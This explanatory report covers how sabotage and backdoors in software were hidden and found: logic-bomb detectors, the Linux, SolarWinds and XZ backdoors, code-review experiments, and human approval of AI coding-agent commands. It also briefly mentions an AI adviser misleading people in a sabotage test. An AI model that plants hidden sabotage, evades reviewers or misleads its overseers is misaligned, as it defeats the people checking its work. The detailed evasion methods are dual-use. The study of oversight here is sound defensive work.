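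Samhi and Bartel describe an example app that reads every incoming text message and executes commands from any that begin with a fixed string. An attacker could use this to steal data from a particular phone months after its owner installed the app. The tool would find the comparison between the message and the fixed string, then analyze what the app does when they match.

Samhi and Bartel ran TSOpen on 508,122 apps drawn at random from a research archive of about 10 million. It finished analysing 405,810 (80%) within its limit of one hour per app, taking 21 seconds on average. It flagged 99,651 apps, about a quarter of those it finished, and reported 522,300 triggers. When it also examined code from the shared libraries that apps include, the number of flagged apps rose to 177,112. They reported a false alarm rate of more than 17%, over fifty times the rate that TriggerScope's developers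 had reported.

Samhi and Bartel then tried to explain the gap. They could bring the false-alarm rate down to about 0.3%, but only by using aggressive filters or a much shorter list of sensitive operations, for example by removing 90% of the list. A tool that doesn't check for most of the harmful things an app can do will raise few false alarms, but it will also miss many logic bombs. TriggerScope's developers read the paper and saw no significant problem with how the two had rebuilt their tool.

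The false alarm rate matters so much because logic bombs are presumably rare. Suppose one app in 1,000 contains one, and a tool finds every bomb. With a false alarm rate of 17%, checking a million apps would produce about 170,000 false alarms along with the 1,000 bombs, so a human reviewer would have to examine about 171 flagged apps to find one bomb. At 0.3%, the reviewer would have to examine about four. But the settings that achieved 0.3% would miss some bombs, and nobody knows the true share of apps that contain one. Samhi and Bartel concluded that the method is unsuitable for automatically finding all logic bombs in a large collection of apps. They thought it could help an analyst who already suspects an app and wants to know where in the code to look.

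The method also depends on someone listing the possible triggers in advance. A comparable tool for company servers might well have flagged Lloyd's bomb, which combined a fixed date with the deletion of files. If it tracked only clocks, locations and messages, it would have missed Lu's kill switch, which was triggered by the status of a user account. Adding account checks to the list would catch the kill switch but also raise more false alarms, because company software checks accounts all the time.

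Difuzer, a tool that Samhi and three colleagues presented in 2022, adds a test of how unusual a trigger is. It extracts features of each check and the code behind it, then uses machine learning to pick out the abnormal ones. In the developers' evaluation, 99% of the items it flagged were suspicious sensitive operations hidden behind a condition, but only about 30% of these were logic bombs. A reviewer may therefore still have to clear most of the flagged code as legitimate.

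### Why a guarded operation is not proof of malice

About 98% of the triggers that TSOpen reported involved time. Legitimate programs also act on dates, as when calendars send reminders or backup programs delete copies after a month. In both, a date check controls an operation that would be harmful at the wrong time, which is the same pattern that static analysis detects in a time bomb.

A logic bomb can have the same code as a legitimate time limit. The difference is what the customer knew and wanted, which the code alone doesn't show. A trial version of a program may stop working after 30 days, but it isn't considered a logic bomb if the supplier told the customer about the limit. Tinley's spreadsheets also stopped working after a set time, but Siemens had not agreed to that.

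Experts may disagree about the condition that triggers the code even after they have found it. In 2023, a group of Polish hackers called Dragon Sector, working with an independent repair firm, alleged that the train manufacturer Newag had put code in its trains that disabled them if other companies repaired them. They said some of the code checked a train's location and stopped the train from running after a stay in a workshop that Newag had not approved. Newag denied the allegations and blamed a campaign by its competitors.

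A reviewer who gets an alarm needs something to check the code against, such as a specification or a colleague who knows which date rules the company asked for. At Eaton, asking any manager why the company's software needed to check whether Davis Lu still had an account would probably have been enough.

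## Three backdoors in widely used software and how they were found

A backdoor in widely used software can reach thousands of organisations, so many more people have a chance to notice it than the kill switch on Eaton's servers, which only Eaton's own staff could have noticed. Attackers have put backdoors into a public copy of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), where the backdoor lasted about one day; the network-monitoring program SolarWinds Orion, where it lasted 263 days; and XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many versions of Linux include, where it lasted five weeks. In all three cases, the first clue came from something other than reading the code.

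### The Linux kernel, 2003

In 2003 the Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel's source code in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, exported the code to a public copy in another system, CVS. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), every change to the master copy came with a pointer to a record of its approval.

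On 4 November someone who had apparently broken into the CVS server added two lines to wait4, a function that lets a program wait for something to happen. The log listed David Miller, a well-known kernel developer, as the author of the change, but he denied making it.

The two lines look like a check that returns an error if a program calls wait4 with two options that make no sense together and its user is root, the all-powerful account with user number 0. But a comparison in the C language needs two equals signs, and the attacker typed only one, so `current->uid = 0` sets the user number to 0 instead of checking whether it is 0. Any program that called wait4 with those two options would have gained full control of the computer. A normal test of the function would not have triggered this, because it would not have combined those options.

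GCC usually warns about a single equals sign in a condition. But the programmer Gervase Markham pointed out in LWN's *Comments on "An attempt to backdoor the kernel"* that GCC gives no warning when the assignment has its own parentheses, as this one did.

Larry McVoy, who ran BitMover, had started checking the CVS copy three months earlier because developers had complained about problems in it. He found that some files were out of date. His check, described in McVoy (2003), *BK2CVS problem (fixed)*, exported the code from both systems and listed any differences. It also calculated a checksum, a short number derived from a file's contents, for each file on the public server and compared it with the checksum of BitMover's own copy. The run took 13 minutes.

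The check flagged the altered file overnight. McVoy saw the alert on the morning of 5 November, confirmed that his export program was not at fault, and restored the file. He told the kernel mailing list that someone had modified the copy directly, which he called "not a big deal", and that the last three log entries lacked the usual pointer to an approved change (McVoy, 2003, *BK2CVS problem*).

McVoy had not yet realised that the change was a backdoor. Another developer asked to see the two lines, and 25 minutes after McVoy posted them, Chad Kitching suggested that they looked like an attempt to backdoor the kernel. McVoy admitted that he had missed the single equals sign, even though he had known that the lines were unauthorised. The checksum comparison had detected the change without anyone having to understand the code.

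The developers disagreed about whether the backdoor could have reached users. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, said it could not have got into an official release, because changes reached him either from developers who used BitKeeper or by email, and emailed changes to core files were read through. Theodore Ts'o, another senior developer, thought a Linux distribution (a packaged version of the system) might have shipped the backdoor if it built its kernel from the CVS copy. McVoy feared that CVS users could have unknowingly sent in the malicious lines with their own work. One LWN reader replied that this would not happen to anyone who used CVS correctly, since its command for listing changes leaves out those made by others.

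McVoy took the server offline to use its disk as evidence, and the copy was back in service by 27 November. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

### SolarWinds Orion, 2020

Companies and government agencies use SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the build system that turns Orion's source code into the program customers install, and added their backdoor there. SolarWinds said in a filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), that the flaw "was not present in the source code repository". A reviewer could have read all of Orion's source code without finding the backdoor, just as nobody could find Thompson's login backdoor in the source of Unix.

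Before adding the backdoor, the attackers put harmless code into the build in October 2019 to see whether it would come out in the finished product, according to testimony by Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (FireEye, 2020) analyses the file that contained the real backdoor. The file carries SolarWinds' own digital signature, dated 24 March 2020.

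SolarWinds released the affected updates between March and June. It notified about 33,000 customers and estimated that fewer than 18,000 of them may have installed the updates, according to *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020).

The backdoor stayed dormant until its file reached a randomly chosen age of 12 to 14 days. If that age was counted from the date of the signature, the backdoor could not have run before 5 April. A customer who tested a new update for a week before installing it more widely would have seen nothing unusual. Once active, the backdoor contacted the attackers through traffic that resembled Orion's own, and it held back if it detected certain security tools.

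The attackers broke further into only a small share of the networks they could reach. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* reports that the campaign breached nine US government agencies. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate hearing, said the targets were around 100 companies and agencies.

FireEye was one of them. In late November 2020 its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, notes that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. According to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, the alert initially had a severity of zero. Someone asked the employee anyway and learned that he had not registered a new phone.

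FireEye assigned about 100 people to the investigation. On 8 December it disclosed that a state-sponsored group had attacked it, but it still didn't know how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace led to a SolarWinds server. With no other leads, the investigators reverse-engineered the whole Orion program from its machine instructions and found the backdoor. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and warned the public the next day. SolarWinds released a fix on 15 December.

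Mandia said the other victims learned of the breach only when law enforcement or a business partner told them. Senator Marco Rubio thought the operation might still have been running if FireEye had not investigated the odd event on its own network. The alert was about a stolen login, not Orion, so no one had acted on any sign of the backdoor itself. The backdoor could have lasted much longer if the attackers had used it only against organisations that would have ignored such an alert.

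### XZ Utils, 2024

The XZ attacker had legitimate access to the project. Using the name Jia Tan, the attacker had contributed for more than two years and earned a maintainer's rights, including the right to publish releases. *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two malicious releases to late February (version 5.6.0) and 9 March (5.6.1).

Most of the backdoor was in the public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data, although no test in version 5.6.0 used them. The instructions for unpacking it were only in the release archives that distributions download and compile. These instructions took effect only under certain conditions, such as when someone was building a package for Debian or for distributions that use Red Hat's package format. An investigator who compiled XZ in the ordinary way would have got a clean program.

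The backdoor targeted the SSH server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. SSH doesn't use XZ directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify the server so that it loads an XZ library. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that SSH uses to check login keys.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, had noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processor time on computers running Debian's development version, and that a tool that checks for memory errors was reporting problems. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes a test in which he tried to log in as a user who did not exist. The server took 0.30 seconds to refuse him without the backdoor and 0.81 seconds with it.

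Freund recorded which instructions the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. The extra time came from the backdoor searching tables of function names for particular functions. He first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's package, then found the same code in the XZ project's own releases. He informed Debian and other distributions privately and published a warning on 29 March.

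He wrote that he was not a security researcher and had not worked out exactly what the attacker had to send to get in. Others helped investigate. Florian Weimer was the first to isolate the malicious code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to check whether a computer was likely to be vulnerable.

Freund also considered whether someone had hijacked the maintainer's account, but thought this less likely because the maintainer had discussed supposed fixes for the memory errors on several mailing lists. The backdoor caused these errors, and version 5.6.1 contained changes meant to stop them. In a reply to Freund's warning, Delalande (2024) asked for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel changes that involved the same person.

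Most distributions that adopted the malicious versions did so only in pre-release editions. Linux Compatible lists security notices for Debian testing, Fedora 40 and Rawhide, Arch, Kali and Gentoo. There are no publicly known victims.

### Dwell times

Dwell time is how long sabotage is in a live system before someone discovers it. For Linux, the live system was the public copy of the code. For Orion, the table counts from the signing on 24 March to 12 December, when FireEye told SolarWinds. For XZ, it counts from the first malicious release to Freund's warning, though he found the backdoor slightly earlier.

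| | Linux kernel | SolarWinds Orion | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 4 November 2003, CVS copy only | October 2019 (harmless trial); backdoored file signed 24 March 2020 | Late February 2024 |
| Release | None | March to June 2020 | Late February and 9 March 2024 |
| First harm | None | 2020, exact date not public | None known |
| Discovery | 5 November 2003 | Intrusion in late November 2020, backdoor by 12 December | By 29 March 2024 |
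| Public warning | 5 November 2003 | 13 December 2020 | 29 March 2024 |
| Dwell time | About 1 day | 263 days | About 5 weeks |

The Linux backdoor had the shortest dwell time because a check that could detect it ran every night. Such a check limits the dwell time to roughly the interval between runs plus the time someone takes to read the alert. SolarWinds had no comparable check on its builds, and Orion's customers had little chance of noticing anything until the attackers moved into their networks. The XZ backdoor slowed down a task people perform many times a day, so users could have noticed the delay from the start.

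### Comparing copies of a repository

McVoy's check compared two copies of the same code on separate machines, so changing only one would cause a mismatch, however innocent the change looked. To avoid this, the attacker would have had to change both copies or tamper with the comparison, part of which McVoy ran on BitMover's internal machines. According to a message on the Linux kernel mailing list (2003), developers' private copies are usually better protected than a public server, and the attacker's choice of the CVS copy is a sign of this.

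The comparison can't detect malicious code in the master copy, because it only checks whether the other copies match. In 2003, Ts'o worried that a clever attacker might get such code in by forging an email from a trusted developer and hiding a small malicious change among plausible ones. XZ's maintainer didn't need to forge anything, because he could add the disguised test files to the master copy himself. A comparison would also have missed the Orion backdoor, because every copy of the source code was clean.

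Independent copies of a repository can still help after a backdoor is discovered. GitHub disabled the XZ repository soon after Freund's warning, which broke the links in his message. Patrakov (2024) then posted replacement links to a surviving copy so that others could keep studying the malicious files.

### Reproducible builds

SolarWinds needed a check on the build step, which turns source code into a finished program. In a reproducible build, independent parties compile the same source code with the same tools and settings and should get the same program, byte for byte. They compare checksums of their results, and any difference means something other than the agreed source and tools has affected one of the builds.

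Compilers and packaging tools often record the build time or a folder name in the finished program. Two untampered builds then differ, and a malicious difference is hard to spot among the harmless ones. Developers first have to remove these variations, for example by making every builder use the same fixed date.

Compiling Orion's source code on a clean machine would have produced a program without the backdoor, which would not have matched the one SolarWinds was about to release. The harmless code from October 2019 would also have caused a mismatch, about five months before the real backdoor. But Orion's source code is not public, so its customers could not have made this comparison. SolarWinds would have had to maintain a second, separate build system or give an outside party access to its code.

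A reproducible build only confirms that the program matches its source. Two people who compiled the altered Linux code would have got identical kernels, both containing the backdoor. Two Debian packagers who started from the malicious XZ release would also have produced identical packages.

The builders can also agree because they share a compromised compiler, as in Thompson's demonstration. In 2009, Wheeler worked on a remedy called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, this second result should match it exactly. If they differ, the suspect compiler may contain something its source code does not. The method fails if both compilers contain the same malicious code.

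### Checking release packages against the source

The XZ backdoor depended on a file of unpacking instructions that was in the release packages but not in the public repository. A distribution could have found the file by comparing the two. It could also have compiled XZ from the repository, where the malicious test files would have stayed inactive.

However, an extra file was not suspicious in itself. Developers often include generated or borrowed build scripts in release packages so that users need fewer tools to compile the program, but leave these scripts out of the repository. The altered XZ file was one of these scripts. To recognise it as malicious, a reviewer would have had to compare it with the original from the project it came from and ask why it had an additional line.

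The attacker could have avoided the mismatch by also putting the instructions in the repository, but then anyone following the project's changes could have read them. For Orion, a direct comparison was impossible because customers received a compiled program, not source code.

| Defence | Linux kernel | SolarWinds Orion | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing copies of the repository | Caught it | Would have missed it | Would have missed it |
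| Reproducible builds | Would have missed it if both builders used the altered copy | Would have caught it, possibly at the trial stage | Would have missed it if both builders used the release package |
| Checking packages against the source | Would have missed it once the altered code was the accepted source | Not possible without compiling the source | Would have exposed the extra file |

Digital signatures would have helped only with Linux. Ts'o had asked for years for a signature on every change, which would have shown that Miller had not made the backdoor change. SolarWinds itself signed the backdoored Orion file, and the XZ culprit clearly had access to the project's signing key (Liguori, 2024).

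### How much was luck

The XZ discovery seems to have depended the most on luck. Freund was using a pre-release version of Debian, and he investigated a half-second delay that most people would have ignored. The attacker could perhaps have shortened the delay by making the search faster, and was already trying to remove the memory errors. If the backdoor had gone unnoticed for a few more months, the malicious version might have been in the stable releases that companies run on their servers.

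But someone other than Freund could have found it. Suppose one user in 100,000 would notice such a delay and trace it to its cause. The chance that at least one of N users does so is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N, which is about 16% for 18,000 users and over 99.9% for a million. These figures are illustrative, but they show how somebody can be likely to discover a problem even when it is a matter of chance whether a particular person does. Pre-release versions give observant users time to find problems before most users install the software.

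Open code also makes a suspicion easier to investigate. Freund could trace the delay to particular files and see who had added them, and other people could check his findings within hours. FireEye had to reconstruct Orion's workings from the compiled program, which few of SolarWinds' customers had the skills to do. In 2003, CITP Blog's *Linux Backdoor Attempt Thwarted* described the opposing argument that an open development process makes it easier to insert malicious code. XZ supports that argument too, since a stranger became a maintainer by volunteering.

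The calculation also assumes that users' chances of noticing are independent. An attacker who removes the delay lowers every user's chance, so even a million users help very little. The known cases leave out backdoors that nobody has found, just as court records leave out undiscovered logic bombs.

FireEye's discovery also involved luck and preparation. The attackers broke into a company that investigates breaches, and its staff followed up an alert the system had rated unimportant. The discovery of the Linux backdoor depended least on curiosity, because McVoy's check would have run that night whether or not he suspected anything. But he had set up the check only three months earlier, because some files were out of date.

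## What changes when code reviewers are warned

Larry McVoy knew that nobody had approved the two new lines in the Linux kernel, but he overlooked the single equals sign that made them a backdoor. Most reviewers have less reason to be suspicious. Two experiments led by researchers at the University of Zurich measured how many more flaws reviewers find when told to look for security problems.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

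Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java code online. About 71% of them had at least three years of professional experience. The code registered new users for a web service, and reviewers were told to assume that it compiled and passed all its tests.

The researchers had planted two flaws in the program. If it failed to save a new user, it copied the database query, including the user's email address and password data, into a log file, where anyone with access to the log could read them. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

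The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group got no special instruction. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instruction as the second, along with a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions from a guide by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security advice. The shorter one had seven questions, all relevant to this code. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws.

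| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

The only unwarned reviewer who noticed the log flaw worked at a bank that emailed its staff about sensitive data in logs, so this person had already received a warning of sorts. The other unwarned reviewers mostly said they had focused on something else, such as the structure of the code, or had overlooked the lines. Those who missed the MD5 flaw most often blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. One had assumed someone else would do a separate security assessment.

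A warning can direct a reviewer's attention to security, but she still has to know that MD5 is weak to recognize the flaw. Lack of knowledge was again the main reason that reviewers who looked for security problems without a checklist missed the MD5 flaw. Checklists didn't solve this either. One participant who had used one reported judging MD5 "a good choice" during the review.

Braz and colleagues found no significant benefit from either checklist, although 32 of the 76 people who received one thought it had helped. But the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The seven-question group found the MD5 flaw 7 percentage points more often than the group given only the instruction, with a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to +28 points.

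### What "eight times more likely" means

Braz and colleagues write that reviewers with a security instruction were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. This figure is an odds ratio, and the odds of finding a flaw are the number of reviewers who found it divided by the number who didn't. It doesn't mean that their catch rate was eight times as high, which would be impossible for the MD5 flaw, since eight times 21% is more than 100%.

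Eight of the 33 unwarned reviewers found at least one flaw, as did 84 of the 117 in the three warned groups. The two measures work out as follows:

- Odds ratio: (84/33) ÷ (8/25) = 2.55 ÷ 0.32, or about 8
- Ratio of catch rates: (84/117) ÷ (8/33) = 72% ÷ 24%, or about 3

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of catch rates when few people in either group find the flaw, but it is much larger when many do. For the MD5 flaw, the instruction alone multiplied the catch rate by 2.9, and the odds ratio is 5.8. For the log flaw, the catch rate rose by a factor of 15, and the odds ratio is 28. Only one unwarned reviewer, a bank employee, noticed the log flaw, and both figures would be about half as large if a second had noticed it.

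None of the 33 unwarned reviewers found both flaws, compared with 43 of the 117 warned ones (37%). An attacker needs only one flaw, so the share who found both may be the more useful figure for a system's owner.

The instruction raised r from 0.03 to 0.46 for the log flaw. The same increase in the billing program's formula would lower the chance that the surcharge fires after 90 days from 62% to 34%. This assumes reviewers would find the surcharge as easily as the log flaw, which is doubtful.

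### Asking reviewers to look again

A year earlier, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues in the Zurich group had tried a different kind of warning in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*. They gave 146 people a program that let employees buy extra vacation days. Each version failed to check something users typed in.

For 80 participants, the flaw was an SQL injection vulnerability, a well-known textbook example. The program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query, so an attacker could type text that the database would treat as part of the command. For the other 66, the program accepted negative numbers, so an employee could "buy" minus five vacation days and receive money instead of paying it. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which the researchers used to check that participants were taking the task seriously.

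After the first review, the researchers told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Those who had missed it could look again.

| Flaw | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of the remaining 28 | 15 of 80 (19%) |
| Negative number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 of the remaining 52 | 45 of 66 (68%) |

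Of the 80 people who missed their flaw at first, 60 missed it again when they knew it was there. Some percentages in the paper don't match these counts. For example, it reports that 40% of participants eventually found the negative-number flaw, but 21 of 66 is 32%.

The warning in the 2021 experiment was more definite than the one in 2022, when reviewers learned only that the researchers cared about security. Only 20 of the 80 people warned in 2021 found the flaw, but all 80 had already missed it once, so this rate is not comparable with the catch rates of the warned groups in 2022. The 2021 experiment also had no group that looked again without a warning, and some of the 20 might have found the flaw by reading the code a second time. The 2022 experiment is better evidence of what a warning adds, because it assigned reviewers to groups at random and everyone reviewed the code once.

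The earlier experiment better shows what reviewers can't find even when they are certain that something is wrong. Two-thirds of the reviewers given code with the negative-number flaw never found it. Understanding the flaw requires no special knowledge, but a reviewer has to think of the attack herself instead of recognising it.

A warning may also narrow what reviewers look for. Nearly half the participants missed the ordinary bug in the first review, and nobody reported it in the second. The contractor's two-euro surcharge isn't a typical security vulnerability, so a reviewer searching for those might miss it.

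### Developers who knew that security would count

Knowing that security mattered also did little to help a group of professional developers write secure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 developers two programming tasks, one with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to connect securely to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. The researchers told the developers in advance that they would judge the code on both correctness and security.

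None of the analysed programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Everyone who wrote the connection program left out a check that the security certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. Only seven developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. The developers rated the security of their solution after each task, and they rated it as insecure in only 11 of 88 cases.

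Mousavi and colleagues then returned to 38 of the saved Copilot conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". It corrected 13 of 14 programs that used an outdated encryption standard or specified none. It added the missing certificate check in 42% of cases, and it overlooked several missing protections in the Gmail programs. As with the human reviewers, a prompt to think about security helped most with the best-known problems. That version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer assistants may do better.

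These developers were judging their own work, and a new reader might have been more critical. But a reviewer who had never heard of the certificate check would not have noticed it was missing either.

### Better discrimination or more readiness to flag

After a warning, a reviewer may catch more flaws because she has become better at telling flawed code from sound code, or just because she is flagging more of both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates these two possibilities.

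The theory assumes that each item makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Flawed items make her more suspicious on average, but some honest code looks odd and some flawed code looks fine. She flags an item if her suspicion exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between her average suspicion of flawed and of honest items, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both, then

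d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

For the MD5 flaw, the instruction raised H from 21% to 61%. Suppose unwarned reviewers wrongly flag 2% of honest programs. The table shows two ways in which the warning could have produced the same increase:

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
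|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 21% | 2% | 1.25 |
| Warned, only readier to flag | 61% | 16% | 1.25 |
| Warned, better at discriminating | 61% | 2% | 2.33 |

The difference matters most when flaws are rare. If ten out of 1,000 programs were flawed, unwarned reviewers would catch about two and raise 20 false alarms. Warned reviewers would catch about six, whether they had become better at spotting flaws or only readier to flag programs. In the second case, they would also raise about 163 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one.

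Neither experiment measured false alarms, because all the participants received flawed code and the researchers counted only whether they found the planted flaws. There are still some signs that the warning made reviewers better at finding flaws. Reviewers had to identify the flaw, which is harder to do by chance than calling a program suspicious. Many unwarned reviewers also said they had been thinking about other aspects of the code, which suggests that the warning drew attention to something reviewers would otherwise have ignored.

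Other responses suggest that the warning lowered the threshold for reporting a problem. Three explanations in the 2021 experiment came from people who had noticed the SQL injection in the first review but weren't confident enough to report it until they were warned. Braz and colleagues also recorded eight mentions of mistaking the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. These mentions are the closest thing to a count of false alarms in either experiment, although those participants had found a real bug.

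The theory leaves out how long a reviewer keeps searching, which matters because she can't become suspicious of a line she never reads. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the log flaw, so part of the benefit of a warning might be that reviewers search for longer.

### When there is almost never anything to find

Each participant in both experiments reviewed one program, and it was always flawed. A reviewer at work may go for years without seeing sabotage, and a warning may have little effect a few months later. The Zurich experiments can't show whether this happens, but psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage X-rays.

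People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect, despite their training.

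People seem to miss rare targets mainly because their threshold for reporting one rises. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that earlier studies consistently found people becoming less willing to say that a target is present, while their sensitivity changed little. People also give up the search sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that both hits and false alarms fall when targets are rare. If a warning works by lowering a code reviewer's threshold, a long run of honest code could raise it again.

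Raising the threshold is not always a mistake. If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, a reviewer does best to flag an item only when the evidence favours a flaw by more than (1 − p)/p to 1, where p is the base rate. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, this gives the following results:

- At a base rate of 50%, the evidence only has to favour a flaw. She catches 84% of flawed items and wrongly flags 16% of honest ones.
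- At a base rate of 1%, the evidence has to favour a flaw by 99 to 1. She catches about 10% of flawed items and wrongly flags about one honest item in 2,000.

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at the 1% base rate is the same as in the first case. An organisation worried about rare sabotage therefore has to convince its reviewers that a miss is much worse than a false alarm. This is difficult if colleagues complain about every false alarm and nobody notices the misses.

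Feedback can strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. Code reviewers seldom get such clear feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. But delayed sabotage gives them misleading feedback. If a sabotaged program works well for months, approving it seems to have been correct, while the author of an honest program can quickly show that a suspicion was wrong.

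Showing people more targets can help them find rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that false alarms rose in an earlier experiment that used bursts of frequent targets.

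Airports already do something similar with a system called threat image projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. A software company could plant known flaws in the code it sends for review, as long as it removed them before release. But when Becker and colleagues had people search for both a T and an O, how much the added displays helped people find each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in them. Practising on code that deletes files on a fixed date might therefore help reviewers spot code like Tim Lloyd's but not code with an unfamiliar trigger.

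Many other remedies have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Becker and colleagues also describe a method that did eliminate the effect. People had to pick the item that most resembled the target in every display, which produces a wrong choice whenever there is no target. The effect returned when other researchers then asked people whether the item they chose really was a target. A manager could ask reviewers to name the most suspicious line in every change, but somebody would still have to decide which of those lines to investigate.

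### Approving the commands of an AI agent

People who supervise AI coding agents do a faster version of this task. These agents write and run programs on a user's computer, and many ask for permission before each command. Nearly all requests are harmless. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of them, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which the computer would not run. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests. The decline fits the prevalence effect, but fatigue could also explain it. Anthropic published these figures to support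 replacing human approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

Players of a browser game with a similar task knew that some commands were malicious. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a report by the game's creator, covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players approved roughly a third of the threats. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but the warning may not be the reason, since threats were also far more common in the game and the commands were different. Auditors in an experiment described later have a similar advantage over reviewers at work, because they know that half of their items are sabotaged.

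Unlike the Zurich experiments, the game recorded whether players blocked harmless commands. Players blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which programmers often do before rebuilding a program. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% of all players did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every command.

The share of threats that players missed fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a game. Time was running out by then, so the rise isn't clear evidence that the warning had worn off.

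Players did worst when a familiar name concealed the harm. The command they missed most often, "npm run analyze", runs whatever script the project has stored as "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The script was visible in a log just above the request, but 65% of players approved the command anyway. Players missed three such commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that stole data or ran hostile code. They missed obviously destructive commands, such as deleting every file on the computer, only 12% of the time.

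### Ordinary mistakes in plain view

The flaws in the two Zurich experiments were even less disguised than those scripts. They were ordinary mistakes planted openly in short programs, with no delayed trigger. Both the name "MD5" and the vulnerable SQL query were visible in the code. By contrast, the trigger in the best of the election-day vote counters was the length of the word "second". The catch rates of 46% and 61% for the openly planted mistakes are therefore probably higher than reviewers would achieve against sabotage by a skilled author.

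The reviewers also had no reason to distrust the author, because the researchers warned them about vulnerabilities but not about a colleague who might have hidden something on purpose. A reviewer who suspects sabotage may read differently, for example by asking why each date check is there, but the experiments don't show how much this would help. No one tried to talk the participants out of their suspicions either, whereas an AI adviser misled people in one of Anthropic's tests.

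Some conditions made the task harder than reviewing code at work. The participants didn't know the code, couldn't question its author and had little at stake beyond a $5 donation to charity for each completed review. A maintainer who has worked on a program for years might notice a change that doesn't belong.

A saboteur can also choose which flaw to plant. One who knows that reviewers are looking for security problems would avoid SQL injection, which 81% of participants eventually found, and use something closer to the negative-number flaw. Of the 52 people who missed that flaw at first, 45 still couldn't find it after the researchers told them the code was vulnerable.

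## Anthropic's tests of whether models can sabotage unnoticed

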